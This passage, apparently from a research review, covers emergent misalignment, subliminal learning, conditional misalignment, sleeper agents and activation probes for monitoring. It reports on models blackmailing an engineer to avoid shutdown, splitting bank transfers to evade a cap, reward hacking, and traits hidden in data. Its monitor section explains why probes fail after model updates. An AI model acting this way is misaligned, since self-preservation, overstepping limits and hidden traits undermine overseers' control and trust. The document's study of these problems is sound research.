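The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, averaged them in groups of up to 20 and correlated the averages, which removes much of the noise. They also reported results from the best layer for each model, though the pattern held across many layers. GPT-5.4's scores correlated at only about 0.6 with human ratings. In the three advice datasets, open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the training data, so some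 of the effect may come from open-endedness. The insecure code dataset did not have this confound and still showed the pattern.

Distance predicts harmfulness less well for small changes in wording. When Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of the eight standard questions, the harmfulness of the answers varied widely but correlated only weakly with distance (−0.06 to −0.12 across the three models they tested). Distance therefore helps explain which topics and kinds of request are affected, but not why one phrasing gets a much worse answer than another.

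Li and colleagues also use this result as their main argument against the persona account. They reason that if fine-tuning simply gave a model an evil character, the model should behave like one instructed to be evil. They compared fine-tuned and instructed versions of four models, using the insecure-code data and a wider set of 2,000 prompts. The correlation with distance averaged −0.75 for the fine-tuned models and −0.08 for the instructed ones.

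The correlation behind that average varied widely between models. For instructed models, it was +0.69 in Gemma and −0.66 in Olmo, and Olmo's fine-tuned version had almost the same correlation (−0.65). The comparison is good evidence against a single evil persona that takes over on every prompt, but weaker evidence against one that fine-tuning makes more active on prompts like the training data. The latter would fit both the distance result and the features that Wang and colleagues found.

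Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide independent support in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* for a link between emergent misalignment and the model's existing representations. They could predict how aligned a fine-tuned model's answers would be from the activations that prompts produced before fine-tuning, even when those activations came from the original pretrained model. The BERT results suggest that other solutions might exist, so they also tried different learning schedules to look for them, but they found no strong run that fitted the narrow data equally well and stayed better aligned in general.

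### How robust is the effect?

Rao and colleagues alternately fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad and good financial advice. In the first runs, the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. About 40 good examples seemed to undo the misalignment, and further training on bad advice did not bring it back. After they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and bad advice could make a realigned model misaligned again.

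Earlier work had also reported an internal signature of misalignment, a sudden turn in the direction of the LoRA weights when it appears. Rao and colleagues saw such turns throughout training, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. They conclude that emergent misalignment exists but that published demonstrations may overstate its robustness.

Measurement adds to the uncertainty. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites a finding that the misalignment rate for the same answers changes substantially with the judge or threshold used to score them. The paper proposes a benchmark that measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately and compares each harmful dataset with a harmless counterpart. Separate scores would show whether two models with the same overall rate misbehave in the same way or whether, for example, one deceives users and the other gives dangerous advice.

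### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from data that seem unrelated to that trait. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) describe the standard experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Researchers instruct one copy of a model (the teacher) to love owls and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains something other than numbers. Then they fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model (the student) on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls. The student often starts naming the owl as its favourite animal.

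Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. The theorem assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights and that the teacher's weights have changed only slightly. A small training step that makes the student imitate the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, then cannot move the student's weights against the teacher's change, and generally moves them partly in the same direction.

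A simplified version of the argument uses squared error. Let *Δ* be the teacher's change in weights, and let *J* be the matrix that describes how small weight changes affect the outputs on the student's training inputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *JΔ*. The student's first step is proportional to *J*ᵀ*JΔ*, and its dot product with *Δ* is |*JΔ*|², which is never negative.

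Suppose a network computes *v*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂) and all three weights start at 1. The input (1, 0) stands for a request for numbers and (0, 1) for a question about owls. Training a teacher to give a higher output on (0, 1) might raise *v* and *w*₂ to 1.1 each, which raises that output to 1.21. Its output on (1, 0) also rises, to 1.1, because both inputs use *v*. A student that starts from the original weights and learns to match the teacher's output on (1, 0) raises *v* and *w*₁ to about 1.05 each. Its output on (0, 1) therefore rises to about 1.05 without any training on owls.

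Suppose a different student computes the same function through two unconnected hidden units, one for each input. If it learns to output 1.1 on (1, 0), its output on (0, 1) stays at 1. The two students behaved identically before training but generalise differently from the same data because only the first has the teacher's internal structure.

The theorem covers a single small step, but real training takes many. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) found evidence, in a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits, that the student's steps can stay aligned with the trait throughout training. In a similar set-up in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), the teacher learned to recognise digits, while its student saw only random noise and copied six extra outputs that had no assigned meaning. The student still became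 good at recognising digits. As the teacher moved further from the shared starting weights, the student's accuracy first rose and then fell, which fits a theorem about small changes.

The type of output the student copies also matters. In another experiment, Zhang and Chen trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothes, and trained the student to copy only the teacher's answers about digits. A small, fully connected network picked up about 40% of the confusion, but convolutional networks, a standard design for images, picked up almost none. So a shared starting point doesn't guarantee that a hidden trait will pass through ordinary outputs.

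In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for language models. They found that an instruction to love an animal acts much like adding a fixed vector to the teacher's activations. The vector makes the teacher more likely to name the animal, and it also has slight, accidental effects on which numbers the teacher picks. A student with the same weights can reproduce those numbers by learning a similar vector, which also gives it the preference. In a different model, the vector for the same animal has different accidental effects. Steering Olmo with its own trait vectors made it worse at predicting number lists that Qwen generated with the same traits.

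#### Must the two models share a base?

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, show that transfer between models does not always require shared starting weights. Cloud and colleagues had found no transfer between models with different starting weights, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared starting weights are required. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia models with 160 million parameters to prefer particular animals, then trained students on number lists these teachers produced. They measured how often a student gave the teacher's preferred animal a higher probability than any control student did and, in those cases, how far that probability exceeded the matched control's.

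| Relation between teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Same data order, different initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 |
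| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer was statistically detectable in every row, so no single shared property is necessary for it. But it was far stronger when teacher and student came from the same pretrained model. In OLMo models with 1 billion parameters, the median rise was 9.6 points for those pairs and between 2.1 and 3.4 for the others. Sharing initial weights produced no more transfer than sharing a pretraining corpus. "Same initial weights" in the second row means the random weights before pretraining, so models that share only those count as having different bases here.

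The advantage of a shared base disappeared when students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of its number lists. Students with a different base often gained as much as students with the same one. Unlike the number lists, these probabilities include those of animal names, so some of this transfer isn't hidden in the same way. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the training signal in one version of the experiment, with a small teacher and a larger student, almost no transfer remained.

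#### Does it depend on the training method?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer from teacher to student was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also mostly disappeared if the student's system prompt (its standing instructions) differed from the one used in fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues then showed that a poorly matched learning rate had caused the pattern across ranks. With the learning rate tuned for each rank, transfer fell steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a rank-one student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, while a student with all its weights trained did so 3% of the time.

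Transfer can also happen without low rank. Feng and colleagues increased transfer at high ranks by penalising large weight changes or adding more varied data, and Tang and colleagues found transfer in a small Pythia model after training all its weights. Feng and colleagues suggest that these constraints favour simple solutions, and that the simple solution here includes the teacher's preference. Alternatively, the constraints may keep the student near the starting point it shares with the teacher, where the theorem applies. Either way, a developer can't assume that light fine-tuning will prevent a trait from spreading between related models.

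### When does a shared base outweigh different data?

Emergent misalignment, the broad effect of fine-tuning on harmful data, appears in GPT-4o, Qwen, Gemma and Olmo, so two models can both become misaligned without sharing a base. A shared base may make the internal changes more alike, but the studies of directions and heads can't show this because they don't compare models fine-tuned on the same data from separate pretraining runs. Subliminal learning provides clearer evidence that the base matters, since the same number lists have a large effect on a student that shares the teacher's base and usually a small effect on other students.

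Among models that share a base, similar training tasks seem to matter more than similar subjects. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) fine-tuned models on misaligned answers for specific combinations of task and subject. A model trained to be a harmful tutor was harmful when tutoring in other subjects too, much more so than a model trained to give harmful critiques. In experiments on artificial data, changing the task sharply reduced the spread of misalignment even when the subject stayed similar.

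Vetter and colleagues also found that the form of the training data matters. They searched a million web documents for text related to the features that cause misalignment and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers derived from the same content did.

The distance result may explain these patterns. If it does, each fine-tuned model should change most on prompts near its training data in the base model's activation space, and two models should change most on the same prompts only when their datasets lie close together. A developer who has tested one customer-support model could then predict the behaviour of another support model better than that of a coding assistant from the same base. An easy test would be to compare how harmful the answers of medical, financial and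 insecure-code models are on each prompt. However, nearly all the evidence comes from deliberately harmful data, and ordinary fine-tuning may produce smaller changes that follow a different pattern.

Because of subliminal learning, similarity of content is not always a good guide to whether two datasets will have similar effects. If a developer fine-tunes one member of a model family on data generated by another, the fine-tuned model may acquire traits of the other that nobody could find by reading the data. The two models could then behave alike in unexpected ways even though their training data look unrelated.

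## Does a single model behave the same way in every context?

A single model does not behave the same way in every context, and the differences can be large. A model that gives almost no harmful answers in ordinary conversation may give many when a prompt resembles its fine-tuning data, or when it has access to tools. This is the most extreme case of shared representations, since the weights are identical in every context and only the input differs.

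### Misbehaviour that needs a cue

Fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, and one proposed remedy is to dilute the bad data with good data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether dilution removes the misbehaviour or only hides it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat, using three seeds for each mixture, and asked every model the eight standard questions 100 times each. They then repeated the questions, using a system prompt to tell the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string, as if it were writing code.

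| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Misaligned answers, no system prompt | Misaligned answers, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, meaning misaligned behaviour that appears only when the input contains certain cues. With the coding prompt, the models gave harmful advice, endorsed extreme views and deceived users on subjects unrelated to code. On certain questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell. This pattern does not show in the averages, but it held when the researchers trained six models per mixture instead of three.

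Insecure code and friendly chat differ in many ways, so a model can easily tell them apart. To test whether a difference in subject alone is enough, Dubiński and colleagues generated 3,000 recipes for fish dishes, each with a poisonous ingredient, and 3,000 harmless recipes for other dishes. They fine-tuned models on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous, and wrote a sea-themed version of each standard question. With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers about how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about the maritime industry. The rate was 0% for a person bored on a road trip and 8.7% for one bored on a fishing trip. These rates are low, and Dubiński and colleagues chose these questions as illustrations. But the training data contained only recipes, so the models had extended the link between fish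 and harm to other subjects.

Another remedy is to fine-tune on harmless data afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 examples of harmless chat. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the coding prompt, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times higher. That is about ten of 2,400 answers (800 from each of three models), and they came mainly from two of the eight questions. This is much weaker evidence than the results for mixtures. It shows that the cue still had some effect, but that the later training had removed nearly all of the misbehaviour even when the cue was present.

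#### Why would the behaviour attach to a cue?

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad data creates two tendencies, one that operates everywhere and one tied to features of the training data. A toy model shows how the remedies could act on them differently. Let *t* be 1 if a prompt looks like a coding task and 0 if it looks like chat, and let the model's tendency to misbehave be

*m* = *u* + *c t*

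where *u* is the general tendency and *c* the conditional one. Insecure code teaches the model that *m* should be 1 when *t* is 1. Any *u* and *c* that add up to 1 will do, so the data leave the behaviour in chat underspecified. If both start at 0, gradient descent raises them equally and stops at 0.5 each. The model then misbehaves in chat, and misbehaves more in code. GPT-4o shows the same pattern after training on insecure code alone, with 20% misaligned answers on ordinary prompts and 65% on prompts that evoke coding.

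Mixing in harmless chat adds the requirement that *m* be 0 when *t* is 0. The only solution is *u* = 0 and *c* = 1, so the model behaves perfectly in chat and as badly as before in code. If the harmless chat comes afterwards instead, *u* falls from 0.5 to 0, but *c* stays at 0.5 because it has no effect on chat prompts and so receives no gradient. The toy model correctly predicts that training in sequence leaves less conditional misalignment than mixing does, but it underestimates the difference, since the real rate fell almost to zero. In a real network the two tendencies evidently share some weights, so training on chat weakens both.

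A tester who knows the cue can look for it, but cues are sometimes hard to guess. Some developers use inoculation prompting, in which a system prompt during fine-tuning makes bad behaviour seem acceptable, so that the model won't show it without that prompt. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on data that lead GPT-4.1 to adopt a Hitler persona when a question asks for a particular answer format. They trained it with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but they nearly always did with the training prompt, and often did with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". In a separate experiment on deliberately wrong trivia answers, inoculation worked better when GPT-4.1 trained on answers it had written itself. With the training prompt, 11.6% of its answers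 were then misaligned, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training data.

### Safe in chat, unsafe with tools

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues found a similar split in a more realistic training process. Dubiński and colleagues report that the models had learned through reinforcement learning to "reward hack", or get high scores by exploiting flaws in how their tasks were graded, and had become more broadly misaligned. MacDiarmid's team then gave them safety training based on human feedback, using chat-like prompts. Misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on agentic tests, in which a model carries out tasks by itself with tools. If a model had sabotaged 20% of its tasks before the safety training, it could still sabotage 14% afterwards. The 70% figure is the highest from several tests, so the typical figure may be lower.

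Anthropic found the problem in its own Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that gaps in safety training were largely responsible, because nearly all of that training consisted of conversations without tools. Such training had been enough for models that people used mostly for chat. Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that a scaled-down version of the company's alignment training, tested on a smaller model, reduced misbehaviour in these scenarios only slightly and stopped helping early on.

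In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the story was not called Claude. Kutasov and colleagues hypothesise that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what its pretraining text suggests an AI would do, and much of that text is science fiction.

Agentic tests usually differ from chat tests in content as well as in tools. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) kept the prompts and rules the same and changed only whether the model had tools. They asked Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B to make bank transfers under rules that capped each transfer at $1,000 and banned splitting payments to get round the limit. Without tools, Llama never gave advice that broke the rules, but with tools it broke or tried to break them in 63% of plain requests and 85% of requests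 that described the transfer as an internal adjustment. In one example, it refused in words to send $2,000, but with tools it sent $1,000 twice.

The comparison is clean but limited. It covers two older models and a single task, and it sets a model's text in one condition against its actions in the other. The abstract also reports that both models complied perfectly without tools, but in the results Mistral's text broke the rule in up to 18% of cases for some kinds of request.

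Good behaviour can carry over from chat to tool use, though, so the format of safety training doesn't by itself determine how far its effects extend. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma and gets a careful answer. The conversations involved no tools, and the user faced the dilemma, not the AI, yet misbehaviour in the agentic scenarios fell to about zero. Training on some 10,000 transcripts of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the test reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the experimenters skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its written principles, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

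### Behaviour that spreads too far

In other cases a model learns a behaviour in a context where it is fine and carries it into one where it is harmful. A scientist should be advised to keep research data so that others can check the results, but the same advice about a mobile app's user data could violate the users' privacy. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* that fine-tuning a model on the first kind of advice can lead it to give the second.

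They built three training sets of 1,000 questions and answers, all appropriate in their own setting. One was about choosing animals by sex for breeding, one about keeping and sharing research data, and one about dangerous acts in factual settings, such as animals jumping from cliffs. They then tested the models on matching questions about gender equality, users' privacy and people's physical safety. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers before and after fine-tuning on the matching set.

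| Model | Gender equality | Privacy | Physical safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.6 → 34.4 | 1.0 → 11.9 | 6.9 → 18.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6 → 29.2 | 0.2 → 15.3 | 6.3 → 17.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0 → 43.6 | 2.4 → 31.2 | 25.8 → 31.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.4 → 51.1 | 2.2 → 28.2 | 20.9 → 27.2 |

Bakman and colleagues call this context confusion. Filtering out harmful training examples can't prevent it, because the training data contains none. General tests mostly miss it too. On the eight standard questions for emergent misalignment, no model gave more than 2% misaligned answers, and training on one subject usually had little effect on the other two.

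The rates show what can happen more than how often it does, because a language model wrote each test question to pair with a training example, and another then made the questions more challenging. Bakman and colleagues also found some evidence using existing data. They took 391 questions from Dolly, a public fine-tuning dataset, that ask the model to choose between options, such as which vehicles to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Fine-tuning on these made models more willing to choose between groups of people, for example when asked which job applicants to avoid. Fine-tuning on 391 random Dolly questions had a smaller effect.

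The proposed explanation is that the model represents the two kinds of question too similarly. Before fine-tuning, the activation vectors of a training question and a test question were almost as close together as those of two training questions. If fine-tuning changes a layer's weights by Δ*W*, it changes the layer's output for an activation vector *h* by *h*Δ*W*, so inputs with similar vectors get similar changes. For example, suppose *h* is (1, 0.1) for a question about research data and (1, −0.1) for one about an app's users. If Δ*W* adds half of the first coordinate to the output, it adds 0.5 for both questions.

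To test this, Bakman and colleagues subtracted the average vector of the test questions from the training activations during fine-tuning, which made the activations for training and test questions less alike. Misalignment fell substantially in most settings. Some of the fall may have occurred because these models also learned their training data less thoroughly. Their average loss on it ended at 1.32, compared with 0.94 after ordinary fine-tuning.

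### What decides whether a behaviour stays or spreads?

The same account could explain two seemingly opposite problems: conditional misalignment, in which a behaviour stays tied to its context and tests elsewhere miss it, and context confusion, in which a behaviour spreads to a context where it does harm. On this account, a behaviour spreads to whatever the model represents as similar to the training data, unless other training examples teach the model to distinguish them. Training on harmless chat, for example, teaches a model to treat chat differently from code. Bakman and colleagues' models had no examples that separated research data from users' data, so nothing stopped the advice from spreading.

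The attempted remedies fit this account. Adding as many as 4,000 general safety examples to the 1,000 training examples did not reliably reduce bad advice about privacy, but adding 50 examples of good privacy advice returned the rate to its level before fine-tuning. General safety data are probably too far from the boundary to help the model learn it. It is hard for a developer to know in advance which boundaries need examples.

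Whether a behaviour should carry over between contexts depends on the behaviour. Developers want refusals learned in chat to carry over to agents with tools, but they want advice about research data to apply only to research data. A training method that made models generalise more, or less, in every case would help with one of these goals and hinder the other.

### What does this mean for related models?

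Identical weights don't guarantee uniform behaviour across contexts, so a shared representation, which is a weaker condition, can't either. Related models could still change in the same way when the context changes. Identical copies do so by definition. For models that share only a base, Kutasov and colleagues' hypothesis is that a model falls back on its pretraining in contexts its safety training didn't cover. If so, models with the same pretraining should fall back on similar behaviour. A developer could then test one member of a family with tools and expect roughly the same change in the others.

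Some evidence suggests that models from the same family behave alike. In every column of the context confusion table, the two Qwen models are more similar to each other than to the Llama models, both after fine-tuning and in how much risk they accepted in physical safety questions before it. This evidence is limited because the table covers only two families, and the models within each family differ in size, so they don't share a base model.

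In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a written set of principles. They then gave these versions and the original the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded answering harmful requests only when the requests were rewritten as maths problems. The original's rate of harmful answers to rewritten requests rose from 8% to 82%, while its answers to plain requests barely changed. The versions trained on the principles learned more slowly but ended at about the same rate on rewritten requests. This training deliberately made the models' behaviour depend on context, so the results provide little evidence about dependence that arises by accident.

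Unrelated models can also respond to context in similar ways. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) gave agents harmless "skills", extra material meant to help with their tasks. The rate of unsafe behaviour on one benchmark rose by 8.5 to 21 percentage points in all five models tested, which came from four developers. To show that a shared base matters, a study would have to find that models with the same base change more alike than unrelated models do.

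*AM-BENCH* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough check. The study put ten models in simulated office jobs and varied whether the agent faced a threat, such as replacement, and whether it had an opportunity to misbehave. Unusually, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano each misbehaved slightly more often with an opportunity alone than with both an opportunity and a threat. The full-sized GPT-5.4 did not. Across the four combinations of threat and opportunity, its misbehaviour rates correlate at about 0.90 with those of GPT-5.4 mini and at 0.98 with those of DeepSeek-R1, which comes from another company. Correlations over four data points are weak evidence, and the benchmark doesn't establish which of OpenAI's models share weights.

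Other results show that closely related models can behave differently. When Khursheed and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating on programming tasks, gpt-oss-20b and its descendants all learned to cheat on such tasks. On short written tasks, the descendants still cheated less than the original, a difference that a tester who compared them only on code would have missed. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), models fine-tuned on different datasets got worse by similar amounts on four standard benchmarks but differed clearly in how they behaved as agents. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values if, before that fine-tuning, they are trained on different documents about how they should behave.

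The models that Dubiński and colleagues trained with the instruction about unexpected characters differed only in their fine-tuning seed. Given the system prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some never claimed to be Hitler and others did so in up to 90% of answers. This is an extreme case, and a different inoculation prompt gave much more consistent results. But it shows that different contexts can trigger a behaviour even in copies of one base model fine-tuned on the same data.

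None of these experiments measures whether the behaviour of ordinary models fine-tuned from one base changes by similar amounts between chat and tool use, which is what a deployer most needs to know. An experimenter could test ten such models in both settings and compare the spread of the changes with the spread among ten unrelated models. Until someone does, a developer who moves a family of models to a new context has good reason to test each model there.

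## Does a probe trained on one model or one kind of input work on another?

A probe trained on a base model often works on models fine-tuned from that base, though probes for some properties fail often. To work on a model with a different base, a probe generally needs some translation between the two models' activations. Even on the original model, it can fail when the style or length of the inputs changes. A probe that works across releases saves people who monitor deployed models from collecting and labelling examples again for each one. Testing a probe on a second model also shows how much related models share, since a fixed probe can only work there if the relevant activations have stayed in roughly the same place.

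### From a base model to its successors

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained a probe to detect harmful requests on each of four base models, then applied it unchanged to two of that model's successors. One was the developer's own chat model. The other was a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled by fine-tuning the base model on about 800,000 examples prepared with its stronger R1 model.

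Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests that use the same alarming words. For example, one safe request is about how to kill a Python process (a running program), and its unsafe counterpart is about how to kill a person. Tsatsos always tested a probe on types of request that were not in its training data.

Tsatsos also computed each model's safety direction, which runs from the average activation vector for the safe requests to the average for the unsafe ones. The rotation in the table is the angle between the base model's safety direction and the successor's.

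| Base model | Successor | Rotation | AUC of base probe on base model | AUC of base probe on successor | AUC of new probe trained on successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Chat | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
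| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Chat | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Chat | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

Moving a probe to a successor changed its AUC by between −0.011 and +0.027. The changes were also small on OR-Bench, a separate set of requests that Tsatsos never used for training (−0.015 to +0.053). The transferred probe did slightly worse than a new one in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033. With only 450 training requests, these estimates are imprecise, and the true loss could be about 0.04 for some of the models.

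The size of the rotation did not reliably predict how well a probe transferred. The rotation also wasn't specific to safety. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a request begins with "How", and distillation rotated most of them by similar amounts.

### How a fixed probe survives rotation

A rotation of 30° sounds large, but unrelated directions would usually be almost 90° apart. A simple model shows how little a probe should lose. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe requests follow two normal distributions with the same spread, and their averages are *d*′ standard deviations apart. The probe's AUC is then

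AUC = Φ( *d*′ / √2 )

If the requests form two equally round clouds in activation space and the safety direction rotates away from the probe by an angle *θ*, the gap that the probe detects shrinks from *d*′ to *d*′ cos *θ*, while the spread stays the same. At 30°, the probe keeps 87% of the separation.

On the distilled Llama model, for example, a new probe had an AUC of 0.930, which corresponds to a *d*′ of about 2.09. A rotation of 35.1° would reduce *d*′ to 1.71 and the AUC to 0.886. The transferred probe's actual AUC was 0.897.

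Transferred probes kept between 88% and 98% of the available separation on the four distilled models, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. This is probably because part of the rotation doesn't affect the probe's score, which depends only on the dot product *w · h*. Suppose a probe has weights *w* = (1, 0), so it ignores the second coordinate, which varies a lot for reasons unrelated to safety. If the average unsafe and safe vectors differ by (2, 1) in the base model and by (2, 3) in the successor, the safety direction has rotated by about 30°, but the gap in the probe's score is 2 in both. Tsatsos calls this pattern exploratory because it is based on four models and the chat models did not show it consistently.

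Safe and unsafe requests were also slightly easier to separate in every successor than in its base model, which offset some of the loss.

### Is the probe detecting harm or alarming words?

A probe could transfer well simply because every model represents the words of the request. To check this, Tsatsos trained a classifier on the text alone. Its best version had an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, well below the base probes' 0.878 to 0.931. On OR-Bench, which compares toxic requests with harmless ones that sound harmful, the text classifier scored 0.640 and the probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840. The Llama probe beat the text classifier by only 0.03 on OR-Bench, so much of what it detected there could have been wording.

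At their default threshold, the base probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic requests and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. But they also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sound harmful, and 38% to 68% when applied to the distilled models. False positives can rise like this with almost no change in AUC, because AUC depends only on how the requests rank. If every score rises by the same amount, the ranking stays the same but more requests cross the threshold.

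Thresholds didn't carry over between datasets either. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe requests caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. A developer who reuses a probe therefore needs some labelled examples from the new setting to reset its threshold.

### When fine-tuning makes a probe stale

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found many more failures. The study trained probes for four properties on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then tested them after twelve kinds of update. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, reduced AUC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases. LoRA fine-tuning did so in 43% of cases, and QLoRA, which fine-tunes a quantised model, in 54%. (These percentages cover many layers and probes but only eight separately fine-tuned models, so they are less precise than the number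 of cases suggests.)

The results depended heavily on which property the probe detected. Across all the updates, probes for private information had large drops in 57% of cases, compared with 36% for harmful requests and 8% for a probe that Duan built from XSTest. Tsatsos also used XSTest, so the choice of requests may explain part of the good result in that study. Tsatsos also picked the best layer for each probe, whereas Duan tested six fixed layers, including some early ones.

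New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so fine-tuning had mostly moved the information rather than erased it. Realigning the updated model's activations, without any labelled examples, also fixed all 111 stale cases in a follow-up test.

Sparse autoencoders similarly transfer well in some cases and badly in others. Tsatsos describes an earlier experiment in which researchers trained an autoencoder on the base version of Mistral-7B, then replaced the chat version's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstructions. This preserved 98.85% of the chat model's next-word prediction performance, compared with 99.01% for an autoencoder trained on the chat model itself. The researchers excluded activations of extreme size, which were fewer than 1% of the total and which the base autoencoder reconstructed very badly.

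The same method failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, probably because the weights of its base and chat versions differ by an unusual amount. Galichin and colleagues later found that autoencoders trained on Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 base models reconstructed the chat models' activations 7% to 8% worse. The base features remained relevant in the chat models but activated in different patterns. A developer who finds a familiar feature in a fine-tuned model therefore can't assume that it responds to the same inputs as it did in the base model.

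### Between models with different bases

Fine-tuned models inherit their base model's coordinate system, but separately pretrained models don't share one. A direction that tracks harmfulness in one pretrained model therefore has no particular meaning in another, even if both have 4,096 units per layer. Tsatsos describes a 2024 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears and then to do harm. A direction that detected this behaviour in one sleeper agent generalised well to others with the same base but different hidden goals. It did not generalise to sleeper agents built on a different base.

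Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, also found that an ordinary probe trained on one model performed no better than chance on another. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and units per layer, so a probe trained on one can run on the other.

Their remedy is to describe each input by its relation to a fixed set of other inputs, called anchors. Both models process the same *k* anchors, *a*₁ to *a*ₖ. The relative representation of an input *x* is then the list of angles between its activation vector and those of the anchors:

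*r*ᵢ(*x*) = arccos( *h*(*x*) · *h*(*a*ᵢ) / ( |*h*(*x*)| |*h*(*a*ᵢ)| ) )

For example, suppose one model represents an input as (1, 0) and two anchors as (1, 1) and (0, 1). The input's relative representation is its angles to the anchors, (45°, 90°). A second model has the same geometry rotated by a quarter turn, so it represents the input as (0, 1) and the anchors as (−1, 1) and (−1, 0). A raw probe with weights (1, 0) scores the input 1 in the first model and 0 in the second, but the angles are the same in both, so a probe trained on the angles works on both.

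Bakker and Louizos joined the activations of all layers into one vector before measuring angles, so they didn't have to match layers between models. They used 300 or 600 anchors. For each target model, they picked the source model whose probe did best on the remaining models, without using labels from the target. The table shows some of the average AUCs.

| What the probe predicts | Probe trained on the target model | Probe from another model |
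|---|---|---|
| Right answer to a two-option question (MMLU) | 0.962 | 0.962 |
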